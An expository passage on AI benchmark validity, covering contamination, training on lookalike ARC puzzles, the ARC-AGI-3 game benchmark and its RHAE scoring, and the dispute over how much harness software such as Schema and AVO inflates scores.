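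Chollet's other condition is that the agent's developers could not have foreseen the variation. Even the auction is a weak test by that standard, because anyone who builds a shopping agent knows about eBay and can prepare for it. An unannounced redesign of Amazon's checkout page might be a smaller change for the agent, but the developers could not have prepared for the details.

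## When a broad test becomes a local one

PHYRE's designers could ensure that five templates were new to their agents because they supplied every task the agents practised on. Someone testing a finished language model lacks this control because the model has already trained on much of the internet. The tester can keep a task out of the benchmark's training set, but the model's earlier training data may still include that task or many like it.

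*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) lists several ways a broad test can become a local one. A web crawler may copy the benchmark's files or a blog post that works through the questions. Developers may fine-tune a model on similar questions, or add the test itself to the training data to raise the score. The result is contamination, which means that the model's training data contains test tasks or close copies of them.

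A secret test set keeps the exact tasks out of training, but developers can still generate similar tasks and train their agents on those. With enough of this training, a broad test can become a local one even if nobody leaks a task. ARC, Chollet's set of coloured-grid puzzles, is the best-documented case.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize now calls the original 2019 benchmark ARC-AGI-1. Each task has a few pairs of grids, typically three, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to keep the largest shape and delete the others. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. It gets two attempts, and every cell in the answer has to be correct. A grid has up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell holds one of ten values, which the files store as digits and people see as colours.

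Every ARC task was written by hand and has its own rule. In Phy-Q's terms, each task is a separate template, with about three levels for practice and one or two for the test. Chollet intended the unique rules to make memorisation useless, and the small number of examples to prevent a system from learning the rule statistically from large amounts of data.

The rules use only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, counting and simple geometry, which children acquire by about age four. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) write in *ARC Prize 2025* that the public training tasks introduce all the core knowledge that the hidden tasks require. Vakde makes the stronger claim, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, that every concept in the evaluation set also occurs in the training set. Phy-Q gives agents a similar guarantee. Such guarantees make the tests fair, but they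 also let developers know which concepts to practise.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format, but its rules often involve several steps or depend on context. People need about 300 seconds for an average task, compared with 30 seconds in ARC-AGI-1. At least two people without any training solved each ARC-AGI-2 task.

The benchmark has two hidden sets of 120 tasks each. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to test commercial models. This requires sending the tasks to the companies' servers, so Chollet and colleagues accept some risk of leaks. Scores on the private set decide the annual contest. Contestants submit their whole system, which runs for up to 12 hours on a computer with four graphics processors and no internet connection.

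### Practising on lookalikes

*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) describes several ways to produce more ARC tasks. RE-ARC, a set of programs, creates new grids for the rules of the public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks. This provides unlimited practice within known templates but no new rules. BARC has a language model read some of these programs and write new ones, each with its own rule. NVARC, the team that won the 2025 contest, worked on a larger scale and trained its model on 3.26 million samples, including altered copies of the same puzzles.

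*ARC-AGI-3* describes a loop that developers of large reasoning models could use. The model invents tasks, solves them, and passes its solutions to a checker that rejects the wrong ones. It then trains on the reasoning that led to correct solutions. ARC suits this method because a program can check whether a solution is exactly right. The loop can produce millions of tasks.

Nguyen and Trinh's generator shows how a rule can be familiar even if nobody has practised it. In the first version, a rule selects an object by one of 50 criteria, such as the largest by some measure, changes it with one of 48 operations, and draws the result in one of 27 ways. Each rule also either counts cells that touch only at a corner as connected or doesn't, so there are 50 × 48 × 27 × 2 = 129,600 possible rules.

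Suppose a model practises on a random tenth of these rules and is tested on one of the others. The test rule differs in only one part from 49 + 47 + 26 + 1 = 123 other rules, and the model will have practised about 12 of them. It will also have used every part of the test rule many times. This is much like the dense sampling that Chollet associates with local generalisation, except that the examples are whole rules instead of photographs.

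In Chollet's formula, practising on lookalike tasks lowers a test's difficulty without changing the test. If the public tasks leave 600 bits of a 1,000-bit solution to be discovered, the difficulty is 0.6. If a million lookalikes then reduce the remainder to 50 bits, the difficulty falls to 0.05, even though the hidden tasks are still secret.

A large number of tasks does not guarantee good coverage. When Nguyen and Trinh checked 89,600 candidate rules for a later version of their generator, about 39% duplicated the behaviour of another rule, in some cases after a rotation or reflection. They removed these and produced 95,993 tasks from 12,000 distinct rules. When they trained NVARC's model further on 1,920 real ARC tasks, its average score on the semi-private set rose from 28.96% to 31.72%, but no version given further training on the synthetic tasks scored higher than the one given only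 real tasks.

The synthetic tasks may have been too unlike the test tasks. Their output grid had the same shape as the input in 10% of pairs, compared with 70% in ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation set. NVARC's model had also already trained on millions of samples, so another 96,000 may have added little. Either way, training on synthetic tasks makes a test local only if those tasks cover the kinds of task in the test.

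### Gemini 3 and the colour code

ARC Prize believes that frontier models have had this kind of practice for both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, though it can't tell whether the companies intended it. Its published evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the grids as rows of digits, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. But in its reasoning the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" and referred to 6 as magenta, which are the colours ARC assigns to those digits.

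Even a model that picked two different colours at random from ARC's ten would match both digits only once in 90 tries. So Gemini had almost certainly learned the code during training, and it recognised the format from the layout of the digits.

This is good evidence that Gemini was familiar with ARC, but it is not evidence that the model had memorised answers. The colour code is the same in every task, so a model could learn it from the public tasks or from web pages about them. Knowing that 3 is green does not reveal the rule of a hidden task. The remark also doesn't show whether Gemini had practised on millions of generated puzzles or had only read about ARC. Chollet and colleagues think the familiarity helps models solve the tasks but say they can't measure how much.

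Testers could replace the digits with arbitrary letters, much as Gu and colleagues renamed the actions in their environments. If a model's score then dropped sharply, the model was probably relying on the familiar format.

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) cites reports that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 trained on ARC-AGI-1's public training tasks. This breaks no rule, since ARC Prize publishes those tasks for training. But it affects how to interpret o3's ARC scores, in which Chollet saw the first signs of genuine fluid intelligence, because o3 was applying new rules in a kind of puzzle it had already practised.

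### From 24% to 91% in a year

The winner of the first ARC contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, the winning team reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a model trains further on the examples in each test task before answering it. Scores fell when the contest moved to ARC-AGI-2, and NVARC won in 2025 with 24.03%.

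ARC Prize announced the 2026 results on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, won with 91.25%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. Four teams passed 85%, ARC Prize's target for its grand prize. Models that run without the contest's limits on hardware and time score higher. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

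Leaked answers are unlikely to explain Chen's score, because the private tasks stay offline. Training on many similar tasks could explain it, since contestants can train their systems on anything beforehand. Faisal's account does not show how much synthetic tasks, test-time training and program search each contributed to the score. The winning systems are open source, so other researchers can measure this by removing one component at a time.

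Simpler systems give some idea of what each ingredient can do alone. Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, which trains a tiny network on a single puzzle and no other data. Vakde trains a small transformer from scratch on ARC's own puzzles. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present AlexNot, which has no neural network and searches for a program that fits the examples.

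| System | Main ingredients | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | Training on one puzzle at a time | 4% |
| Vakde's transformer | Training on ARC's own puzzles | 7% |
| AlexNot | Program search | 13.33% |
| NVARC | Synthetic tasks and test-time training | 24.03% |
| AlexNot with NVARC | All of NVARC's ingredients and program search | 31.53% |

The scores come from different sets of ARC-AGI-2 tasks, so small differences between them mean little. Still, the systems that didn't use synthetic tasks all scored well below NVARC, and program search seems to have solved some tasks that NVARC could not.

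NVARC's score does not separate the effect of synthetic tasks from that of test-time training. Cole and Osman (2025), in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*, measured the effect of test-time training separately on ARC-AGI-1. They started with a network trained only in advance. They had it solve several altered versions of each puzzle, undid the alterations and took a vote among the answers, which raised its accuracy on the private set 2.6-fold. Test-time training then brought a further threefold increase, so their system needed more than training in advance.

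Contest scores also depend on how well a team uses the 12 hours. Nguyen and Trinh raised the score of Qwen3.8-27B, an open reasoning model, from 26.81% to 44.03%. They trained it on 1,036 of its own successful solutions, but most of the gain came from changes to how it ran during the test. For example, it made one long attempt at every puzzle before trying any a second time. The original model had already scored 42.36% without a time limit, so the changes mainly recovered points it had lost to the limit. With a larger model and a tool for checking programs, Nguyen and Trinh reached 56.67%.

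This fits what Chollet and colleagues wrote in January 2026, when the record was still 24%. They thought the main obstacle to reaching the 85% target was engineering rather than a lack of new scientific ideas.

### Whether practice counts as an ability

These scores can also be read more favourably, because each hidden rule is new to the model however much it has practised, and it has only about three examples to learn from. A student who gets better at puzzles by solving thousands of them has learned something about how to solve them, without cheating. Cole and Osman defend deep learning for ARC on similar grounds, arguing that a network can learn to adapt to new tasks as it processes them.

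Exposure to ARC material in training doesn't seem to be enough for a model to do well on the test. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that language models that answer without reasoning first still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, although their training data also came from an internet that contained a lot of ARC material. If the hidden tasks required only recall, these models should have done better.

The loop in which a model invents and checks its own exercises could be an ability in Chollet's sense, because it turns computing time into new skills. A model that can teach itself coloured-grid puzzles this way might be able to teach itself other things.

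ARC Prize replies that the method works only where a model already knows a lot about the domain and there is a way to check its answers. People can reason without either advantage. Under Chollet's formula, a system that needs a million practice puzzles also gets less credit than a person who needs three examples, even if both find the same rule.

If developers know that a test will contain coloured-grid puzzles, build a generator and a checker, and train a model for months, they have done much of the adapting themselves. It would be strong evidence of broad generalisation if a model met an unfamiliar kind of puzzle during a test, identified a need for practice and generated its own exercises within the time limit, because the practice would then be part of how the model adapts. ARC scores can't distinguish between these cases, because developers have had access to the format since 2019.

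### Keeping a test unfamiliar

*ARC-AGI-3* recommends that private tasks differ in kind from any public examples. A developer who generates lookalikes of the public tasks would then be preparing for the wrong test. Something similar may have happened with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, for which ARC Prize recorded 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026 but only 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, which was then four months old. The gap is weak evidence about the effect of familiarity, though, because ARC-AGI-3's games also require exploration and memory, which ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles do not.

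The recommendation has a drawback. Developers use public examples to learn what the test measures and to find simple technical faults, such as a system that misreads the grid. The less the private tasks resemble the public examples, the harder it is to say why a system failed. The difference also matters less as developers learn what the private tasks are like. ARC Prize is retiring ARC-AGI-2 from its contests after 2026 and, according to Faisal, plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.

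Another remedy is to write new tasks of the same kind and compare a model's results on the old and new ones. *Continual-ARC* (2026) reports this comparison for tasks in the style of ARC-AGI-2. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 95% of the newly written rules and 91% of the public tasks, which suggests that it was not relying on remembered answers to the public ones.

That comparison depends on the two sets being equally hard. The researchers selected the new rules so that another model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, solved 32% of each set, and they dropped two rules that Opus solved only half the time. If both models had memorised some public tasks, the selection could have hidden this by making the new set easier. Difficulty ratings from people who had seen neither set would avoid this problem. Even then, fresh tasks show only whether a model has memorised particular answers. A model that has practised on a million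 similar tasks will do equally well on old and new ones.

Beger and colleagues asked new questions about the familiar ARC-AGI-1 training tasks. Besides solving each task in the normal way, a model had to write a program for the rule, judge whether other pairs of grids followed it, invent a pair that did, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. The three proprietary models tested, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 84–89% of the tasks in the normal way. Each of the five models in the study passed all five additional questions on only 21–58% of the tasks.

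Part of that drop is expected from probability alone, since a model with an independent 90% chance of getting each of five questions right would get all five right only 59% of the time. But Beger and colleagues also found that models often contradicted rules they had stated correctly, which suggests that producing the right grid is a narrower skill than it appears.

Beger and colleagues also wrote 50 new tasks, on which the models passed all five questions only 1–8% of the time. The new tasks were probably harder (they estimate between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2), so unfamiliarity may explain only some of the drop. Because they have published the tasks, later models may train on them.

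Testers can also look for contamination directly, but the methods give different results. Reddy M and Karmakar applied two of them to 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. A web search found 13.8% of the questions online together with their answers. The other method hid either a word in the question or one of the wrong answers and tested whether six models could restore it. It flagged 72.5% of the questions on average, but this figure is probably too high, because a language model can often guess a missing word from its context.

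When 100 other questions were reworded to refer to their subjects indirectly, the models' average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. This may be because the original wording was familiar, or because indirect questions are harder to understand.

All three checks look for traces of particular questions, so they can miss training on lookalike ARC tasks, which may share no grids with the hidden tasks they resemble. Testers would need the developers' training records to find out whether a model was trained on lookalikes.

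## ARC-AGI-3 and the dispute over supporting software

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, after concluding that practice on lookalike puzzles had compromised its two earlier benchmarks. The new benchmark consists of small video games without instructions, and the hidden games are deliberately unlike the published ones. At first, no frontier model reached 1%. In September, ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on hidden games with two harnesses (the software around the model), and it scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other. By then, ARC Prize and OpenAI had disagreed in public about what harness a model should have during the test.

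### Games without instructions

In each game, the player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. It has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. The game waits for the player's next action, so slow thinking carries no penalty. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), the player also receives the current state of the game, its progress through the levels and the available actions. Nobody tells it what the objects are, what the keys do or how to win.

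In LS20, one of the public games, the player carries a symbol that has to match a target. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes some of the complications. Touching a marker on the grid rotates the symbol, and on one level the marker moves. The player has limited energy, and each refuelling station works only once. A newcomer has to discover all this by moving around and watching what changes.

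ARC Prize set up a small game studio to make the games. Its designers could rely only on core knowledge, which here also includes gravity and the idea that some things pursue goals. They had to avoid letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". Every game had to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the set. ARC Prize checked this partly by comparing the lengths of solution programs.

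Each ARC-AGI-3 game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. ARC Prize's general limit for random play is one win in 10,000 tries, but it tolerates more lucky wins on the tutorial. In the game LS20, for example, random play wins the tutorial about once in 355 tries.

Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and ARC Prize considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level on their first encounter. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this selection rule, so it means that some people can solve each game, not that a typical person can solve them all.

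The finished benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for ARC Prize's annual contest. The private games use a wider range of mechanics than the public ones, and few mechanics appear in both. A developer who studies the public games therefore learns the format but little about the rules in the test.

### Two kinds of overfitting

*ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes two ways in which preparation can inflate a score. One is task-specific overfitting, in which someone prepares an agent with knowledge of particular games and then tests it on the same games. To demonstrate the problem, ARC Prize published a program that scores 100% on the public set by replaying human moves. Chollet's imaginary lookup table would do the same.

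Domain-specific overfitting occurs when someone prepares an agent for ARC-AGI-3 games in general. They might train it on thousands of similar synthetic games, or write strategies for such games into its harness. The agent could then do well on games that neither it nor its developers have seen and still be useless at anything else.

Hidden games guard well against task-specific overfitting but less well against domain-specific overfitting, because they have the same grid and controls as the public games. ARC Prize therefore also restricted its official leaderboard to models that nobody has specially prepared, and it accesses them through the same general-purpose interface that paying customers use. In the original set-up, models had no tools. ARC Prize gave every model the same short prompt, telling it that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and that its whole reply would carry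 over to the next turn.

ARC Prize compares this to a person who walks into its test centre knowing nothing about the games. In Chollet's terms, the official score is supposed to measure developer-aware generalisation. Developers can show what a harness can do on ARC Prize's separate *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where they report their own ARC-AGI-3 scores on the public games.

### Scoring by the number of actions

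The score compares an agent's actions with those of people playing the same level for the first time. ARC Prize calls it relative human action efficiency, or RHAE. For one level, let h be the human baseline and a the number of actions the agent took. The level score is:

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

To find h, ARC Prize ranks everyone who completed the level by number of actions and uses the middle person's count. If four or five people completed it, the middle person is the one in third place.

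A game's score is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. If the game has n levels and the agent completes the first k, the game score is:

E = min( (1 + … + k) / (1 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + … + n) )

Levels that the agent did not complete score zero. The benchmark score is the average of E over all the games.

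Suppose that a game has five levels, each with a human baseline of ten actions. An agent completes the first four in 10, 10, 20 and 40 actions and fails the fifth:

| Level | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.0625 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Failed | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | | 15 | 4 |

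The agent scores 4/15, or 26.7%, although it completed four of the five levels. It would score 36.7% if the formula did not square the ratio. ARC Prize squares the ratio so that an agent can't earn much credit by trying everything. To save money, ARC Prize also stops an agent that has used five times the baseline on a level. The cutoff has little effect on the score, because finishing later would have earned less than 4% for the level.

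The paper is inconsistent about the maximum score for a level. The maximum is 115% in the text, but the formula allows 132% because it squares the ratio after capping it at 1.15. An agent that completes all five levels, taking 8 actions on each of the first four and 16 on the last, scores 100% by the formula and about 90% with the 115% maximum. With either maximum, an agent can be slower than people on some levels and still score 100%, because extra credit from other levels makes up for it.

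A score of 100% is well above what most people achieve. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the average human tester scored an estimated 48% on the public games. The baseline for a level excludes everyone who failed it, while the average counts those failures as zeros.

RHAE counts only actions that affect the game, not reasoning, calculations or calls to other software. An agent that has worked out the rules can therefore try thousands of moves in its own simulation, and only the moves it plays in the real game count. Harness developers have made good use of this.

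### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the semi-private games. Newer models did no better for a while. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Scores then rose very quickly:

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
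| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| By December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| By December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| By December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

Faisal reports the figures in the last three rows. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) had already reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%.

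The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward any notes it keeps. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that the model's developer designed. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

The choice of harness affects comparisons between models. Claude Fable 5.2 is 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness, but Faisal gives no adapter score for Claude Fable 5.2, so it is unclear which model plays better when each has its full memory. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports, including one from Constantin's own outlet, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although those scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, the score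 rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still an eightfold increase in about two months.

The adapter also made Astra's score depend much less on its reasoning effort. With the standard harness, ARC Prize found that lowering the effort from maximum to medium reduced the score from 62.7% to 38.6%. It also raised the cost of the run from about $26,000 to $48,000, because Astra needed more moves to solve the games. With the adapter, the same change reduced the score only from 98.6% to 98.4%. The 99.9% score came from a run at high effort, which is between medium and maximum. ARC Prize runs each test once, so differences this small are probably due to chance.

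Constantin adds that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". If the model does no private reasoning at that setting, the adapter had none to preserve, and much of the benefit presumably came from the adapter's better record of earlier moves.

### What the official set-up threw away

ARC Prize based its early objection to harnesses partly on an experiment. It hired researchers to build general harnesses with access to only three public games (LS20, FT09 and VC33), then tested the harnesses on the full public set. The results were close to all or nothing. On a variant of TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such harnesses' performance on games their builders have seen does not carry over to unseen games.

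That conclusion is too strong. TR87 was not one of the three games the harness's builders had prepared for either, yet the harness raised the model's score on it from zero to nearly perfect. The experiment shows that the benefit was uneven. It also shows, as ARC Prize acknowledges, that the model could read the grids and use the controls, since it played TR87 well with the right support.

The Duke harness mainly gave the model a better memory. A single frame has 4,096 cells, so a long game soon exceeds the amount of text a model can process at once. The harness kept the full history outside the model and let the model write Python code to search it. According to Faisal, Alexis Fox and co-authors later won first place in the 2026 paper contest with a similar approach.

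OpenAI published its objection to the official set-up in late July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The company had been puzzled that a model able to solve longstanding problems in mathematics could barely play simple puzzle games. Its staff examined the attempts and found two causes in the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, which is room for about 42 frames at one character per cell.

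OpenAI then ran Sol on the public games with retained reasoning and compaction, both of which it uses in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI says Sol wrote less because it no longer had to reinterpret the game before every move.

OpenAI's complaint is reasonable, but the official set-up did give Sol some memory. Sol's context still included its recent moves and the brief notes it had written with them, and the prompt stated that its reply would carry over. A model that wrote down its conclusions could have kept them for a while. Claude Fable 5.2, a later model, showed that this is possible by reaching 81.2% with the standard harness. That harness therefore partly measures how well a model writes notes for its own later use.

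People in ARC Prize's test centre can remember what they were thinking one move earlier without writing anything down. If the aim is to test a model the way ARC Prize tests those people, a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between moves comes closer than one that discards it.

Chollet largely accepted the point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He considers general settings fair if they weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them. He acknowledged that models from different companies would then play under different conditions, but found this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes separate results for the two harnesses.

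The article about Sol also mixes up the sets. Its headline says Sol beat Claude Opus 5 by 38.3% to 30.2%, but these figures don't show which model was better, because Sol's score came from the public games and Opus 5's was an official score. With the official harness, Sol also did better on the public games than on the semi-private ones.

Constantin's title goes too far in the other direction by crediting Astra's 99.9% to the harness and not the model. Sol reached only 38.3% with similar memory features. The adapter helped Astra a great deal, but only because Astra was already much better than Sol at the games.

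### Schema and AVO

Other developers have gone far beyond restoring a model's memory. GPT-5.6 Sol is the best illustration, because OpenAI and Zeng and colleagues have between them run it at maximum effort on the same 25 public games with four kinds of software:

| Software around GPT-5.6 Sol | What the model has | Score on public games |
|---|---|---|
| Official harness | Recent moves and brief notes | 13.3% |
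| OpenAI's two settings | Its earlier reasoning and a condensed history | 38.3% |
| Codex | Lasting notes, code and shell commands | 62.3% |
| Schema | Tools for testing and planning with programs | 96.7% |

The model was the same throughout. The two teams may have differed in details such as limits on the number of actions, but differences this large need another explanation.

Schema, the harness that Zeng and colleagues built, has a model study a game as a scientist studies a natural phenomenon. The model writes a program that predicts the next frame from the current one and the chosen action. The harness runs the program on every move so far and lists the wrong predictions, and the model revises the program until none remain. The model then picks a goal, and the harness uses the program to search for a series of moves that reaches it. The harness plays those moves one at a time and stops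 as soon as a prediction is wrong.

On the second level of LS20, an agent without this last safeguard assumed that refuelling stations were reusable. It carried on for 42 actions after the first failed prediction, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy.

Zeng and colleagues measured what each part of the harness contributes by removing it. With the complete harness, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.9% on the ten public games with the longest human baselines. The score fell to 62.3% without the check against past moves, 59.2% without the planning tools and 52.4% without the stop after a failed prediction. When the model had to describe the rules in ordinary prose instead of a program, it scored 58.8%.

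Planning inside a program is especially valuable under RHAE because simulated moves don't count as actions. On the fifth level of LS20, the agent took 65 actions with the planning tools and 233 without them, even though its program had predicted every earlier move correctly. Since the score depends on the square of the ratio of human to agent actions, that difference can change the score by a factor of almost 13.

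Schema's best result is 99.2%, with Claude Fable 5, which completed all 183 levels using 57% of the actions in the human baselines. The same model scored 58.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Zeng, Wang and colleagues' earlier announcement, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, gave 98.98%, but this figure combined two models. Opus 4.8 played first, Fable 5 replayed any game on which Opus scored below 80, and the better score counted. The later 99.2% result used Fable 5 alone.

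In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported a score of 100% for its agent AVO, which uses Claude Opus 5. AVO is a coding agent with a lasting memory and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. NVIDIA first used it to speed up programs for graphics processors. AVO completed all 183 public levels with 12% fewer actions than VISTA, another harness. NVIDIA compares the 100% with a 30% baseline for Opus 5 alone. The 30% matches the model's official score, so NVIDIA is probably comparing AVO's result on public games with Opus 5's result on semi-private ones.

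All the ARC-AGI-3 scores for Schema and AVO come from the public games, which ARC Prize does not consider a measure of progress towards general intelligence. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), which also reached almost perfect scores on these games, interprets its results as saturation of the public set only. It notes that GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games were public and may have been trained on them. Its testers hid the name of the benchmark and of each game, but a model could still recognise a game by how it looks or behaves.

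Memorising the games probably doesn't explain the whole effect of these harnesses, because Sol had the same training when it scored 13.3%. More plausibly, developers improved their software in ways that suit those 25 games, perhaps without meaning to, and nobody can rule this out from public scores.

It is unclear whether the public games are easier. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private ones as significantly harder, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public ones as harder than the semi-private set. Sol's two scores with the official harness, 13.3% and 7.8%, fit the paper's description, but they come from only one model.

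### General aids and knowledge of the test

Chollet's rule is easy to apply to the extreme cases. Retained reasoning contains nothing specific to the games, and the same setting is on when a model writes accounting software. A recording of human moves, by contrast, contains the entire solution. Most harnesses fall between these extremes, and a useful way to assess them is by how much of the solution their developers have supplied.

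Reki, who came second in the June round of ARC Prize's contest, built a little hand-made guidance into the agent. According to ARC Prize, the agent falls back on hard-coded rules when it has to click on something, and prefers small, button-like shapes in rare colours. These rules would probably help with grid-based computer games that Reki has never seen, but a person worked them out, and they would not help an agent book a flight. ARC Prize's definition of domain-specific overfitting covers this sort of help.

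The form of the observations can also help the model. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* notes that the benchmark doesn't specify this form, so a harness can show the model raw images, grids of symbols, summaries of objects or lists of what changed since the last move. A summary of objects gives the model part of the solution, because working out which cells belong together is part of the puzzle. In Phy-Q, the Q-network that received a list of objects did better on the local test than the one that received screenshots.

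Schema is a harder case because its tools contain no facts about any particular game, and Zeng and colleagues also tested it on other benchmarks. DiG-bench consists of text games with hidden rules, which use short strings of characters instead of a grid. GPT-6 Astra at medium effort won 19 of the 21 public games with Schema, compared with 11 in a basic harness. A harness designed only for coloured grids would not have helped with these strings. On MazeBench, a much longer exploration game, Schema reached the median of the top 50 human players.

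All three benchmarks are computer games, though, and a program can in principle reproduce a computer game's rules exactly. Schema depends on this when it checks each prediction against what happened. In Wozniak's coffee test, no program could predict exactly what a robot's camera will show when the robot opens a cupboard, so almost every prediction would count as a failure unless someone decided how much error to allow. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models* likewise leaves open whether such methods help in noisier or less structured settings. Schema's developers have therefore contributed more than a general aid, but the knowledge they contributed is about a large class of rule-governed worlds, and only incidentally about ARC-AGI-3.

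NVIDIA describes AVO as a general-purpose agent and reports that it changed only the environment-specific tools and evaluation. This supports the claim that the rest of the system is general. But a developer's knowledge would enter through task-specific tools, and *ARC-AGI-3* counts even the choice of tools as a possible form of human help.

Tufa Labs, which won the June round, let a small open model write and run Python and otherwise left it to improvise. The team found that tools they had built by hand made the model play worse.

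Frontier models also increasingly do work that once required a harness. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the game and plan its moves. Schema requires a model to do something similar, but Astra did it without Schema. *ARC-AGI-3* had predicted that the best harness ideas would end up inside models. Its example is chain-of-thought reasoning, which began as an outside technique applied to GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1.

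A rule about harnesses can't completely keep developers' knowledge out of the test, because developers can either write a strategy into the software around a model or train the model to use the strategy by itself. Training it on ARC-AGI-3 lookalikes would be domain-specific overfitting as much as writing the strategy into the software, and it would be harder to detect.

### Using unseen games to decide

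Testers can find out how far a harness generalises by freezing it, then running the same model with and without it on games its developers have never seen. Suppose a model scores 20% without a harness on both public and unseen games. One harness raises its score to 95% on public games but only 30% on unseen ones, while another raises it to 60% on both. The first harness would rank higher on a public leaderboard, but most of its benefit would be specific to the public games, so the second would be the better choice for a new game.

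Memory features have passed this test. On hidden games, the adapter added 37 points to GPT-6 Astra's score, and the gap between the two harnesses was 30 points for GPT-6.2 Astra and 48 for Gemini 4 Argon. The benefit therefore extends beyond the public games and OpenAI's models.

Developers of other harnesses can apply for a similar check, although ARC Prize accepts few applications. The code has to be open source, and a run may take at most 12 hours and cost at most $10,000. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize accepts a new score only if the results on public and semi-private games are within 15 percentage points of each other. A harness that scores 99% on the public games would need at least 84% on the semi-private ones.

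The annual contest provides more evidence about unseen games, because ARC Prize scores every entry on hidden ones. Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, who came third in June, found that results on public games did not reliably predict a system's place on the leaderboard. Murad's best run had all the extra machinery in the harness switched off. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won the full-year ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. Schema and AVO scored much higher on the public games, but contestants have much less computing power, so the difference does not show that those harnesses would fail on hidden games.

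Another approach is to let the agent improve its own harness. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) compares a system that can revise only its memory between attempts with one that can also rewrite its skills and tools. If an agent develops a tool during the test for a game its developers have never seen, they can't have put knowledge of that game into the tool. However, the experiment used the public games, so the model may already have known something about them.

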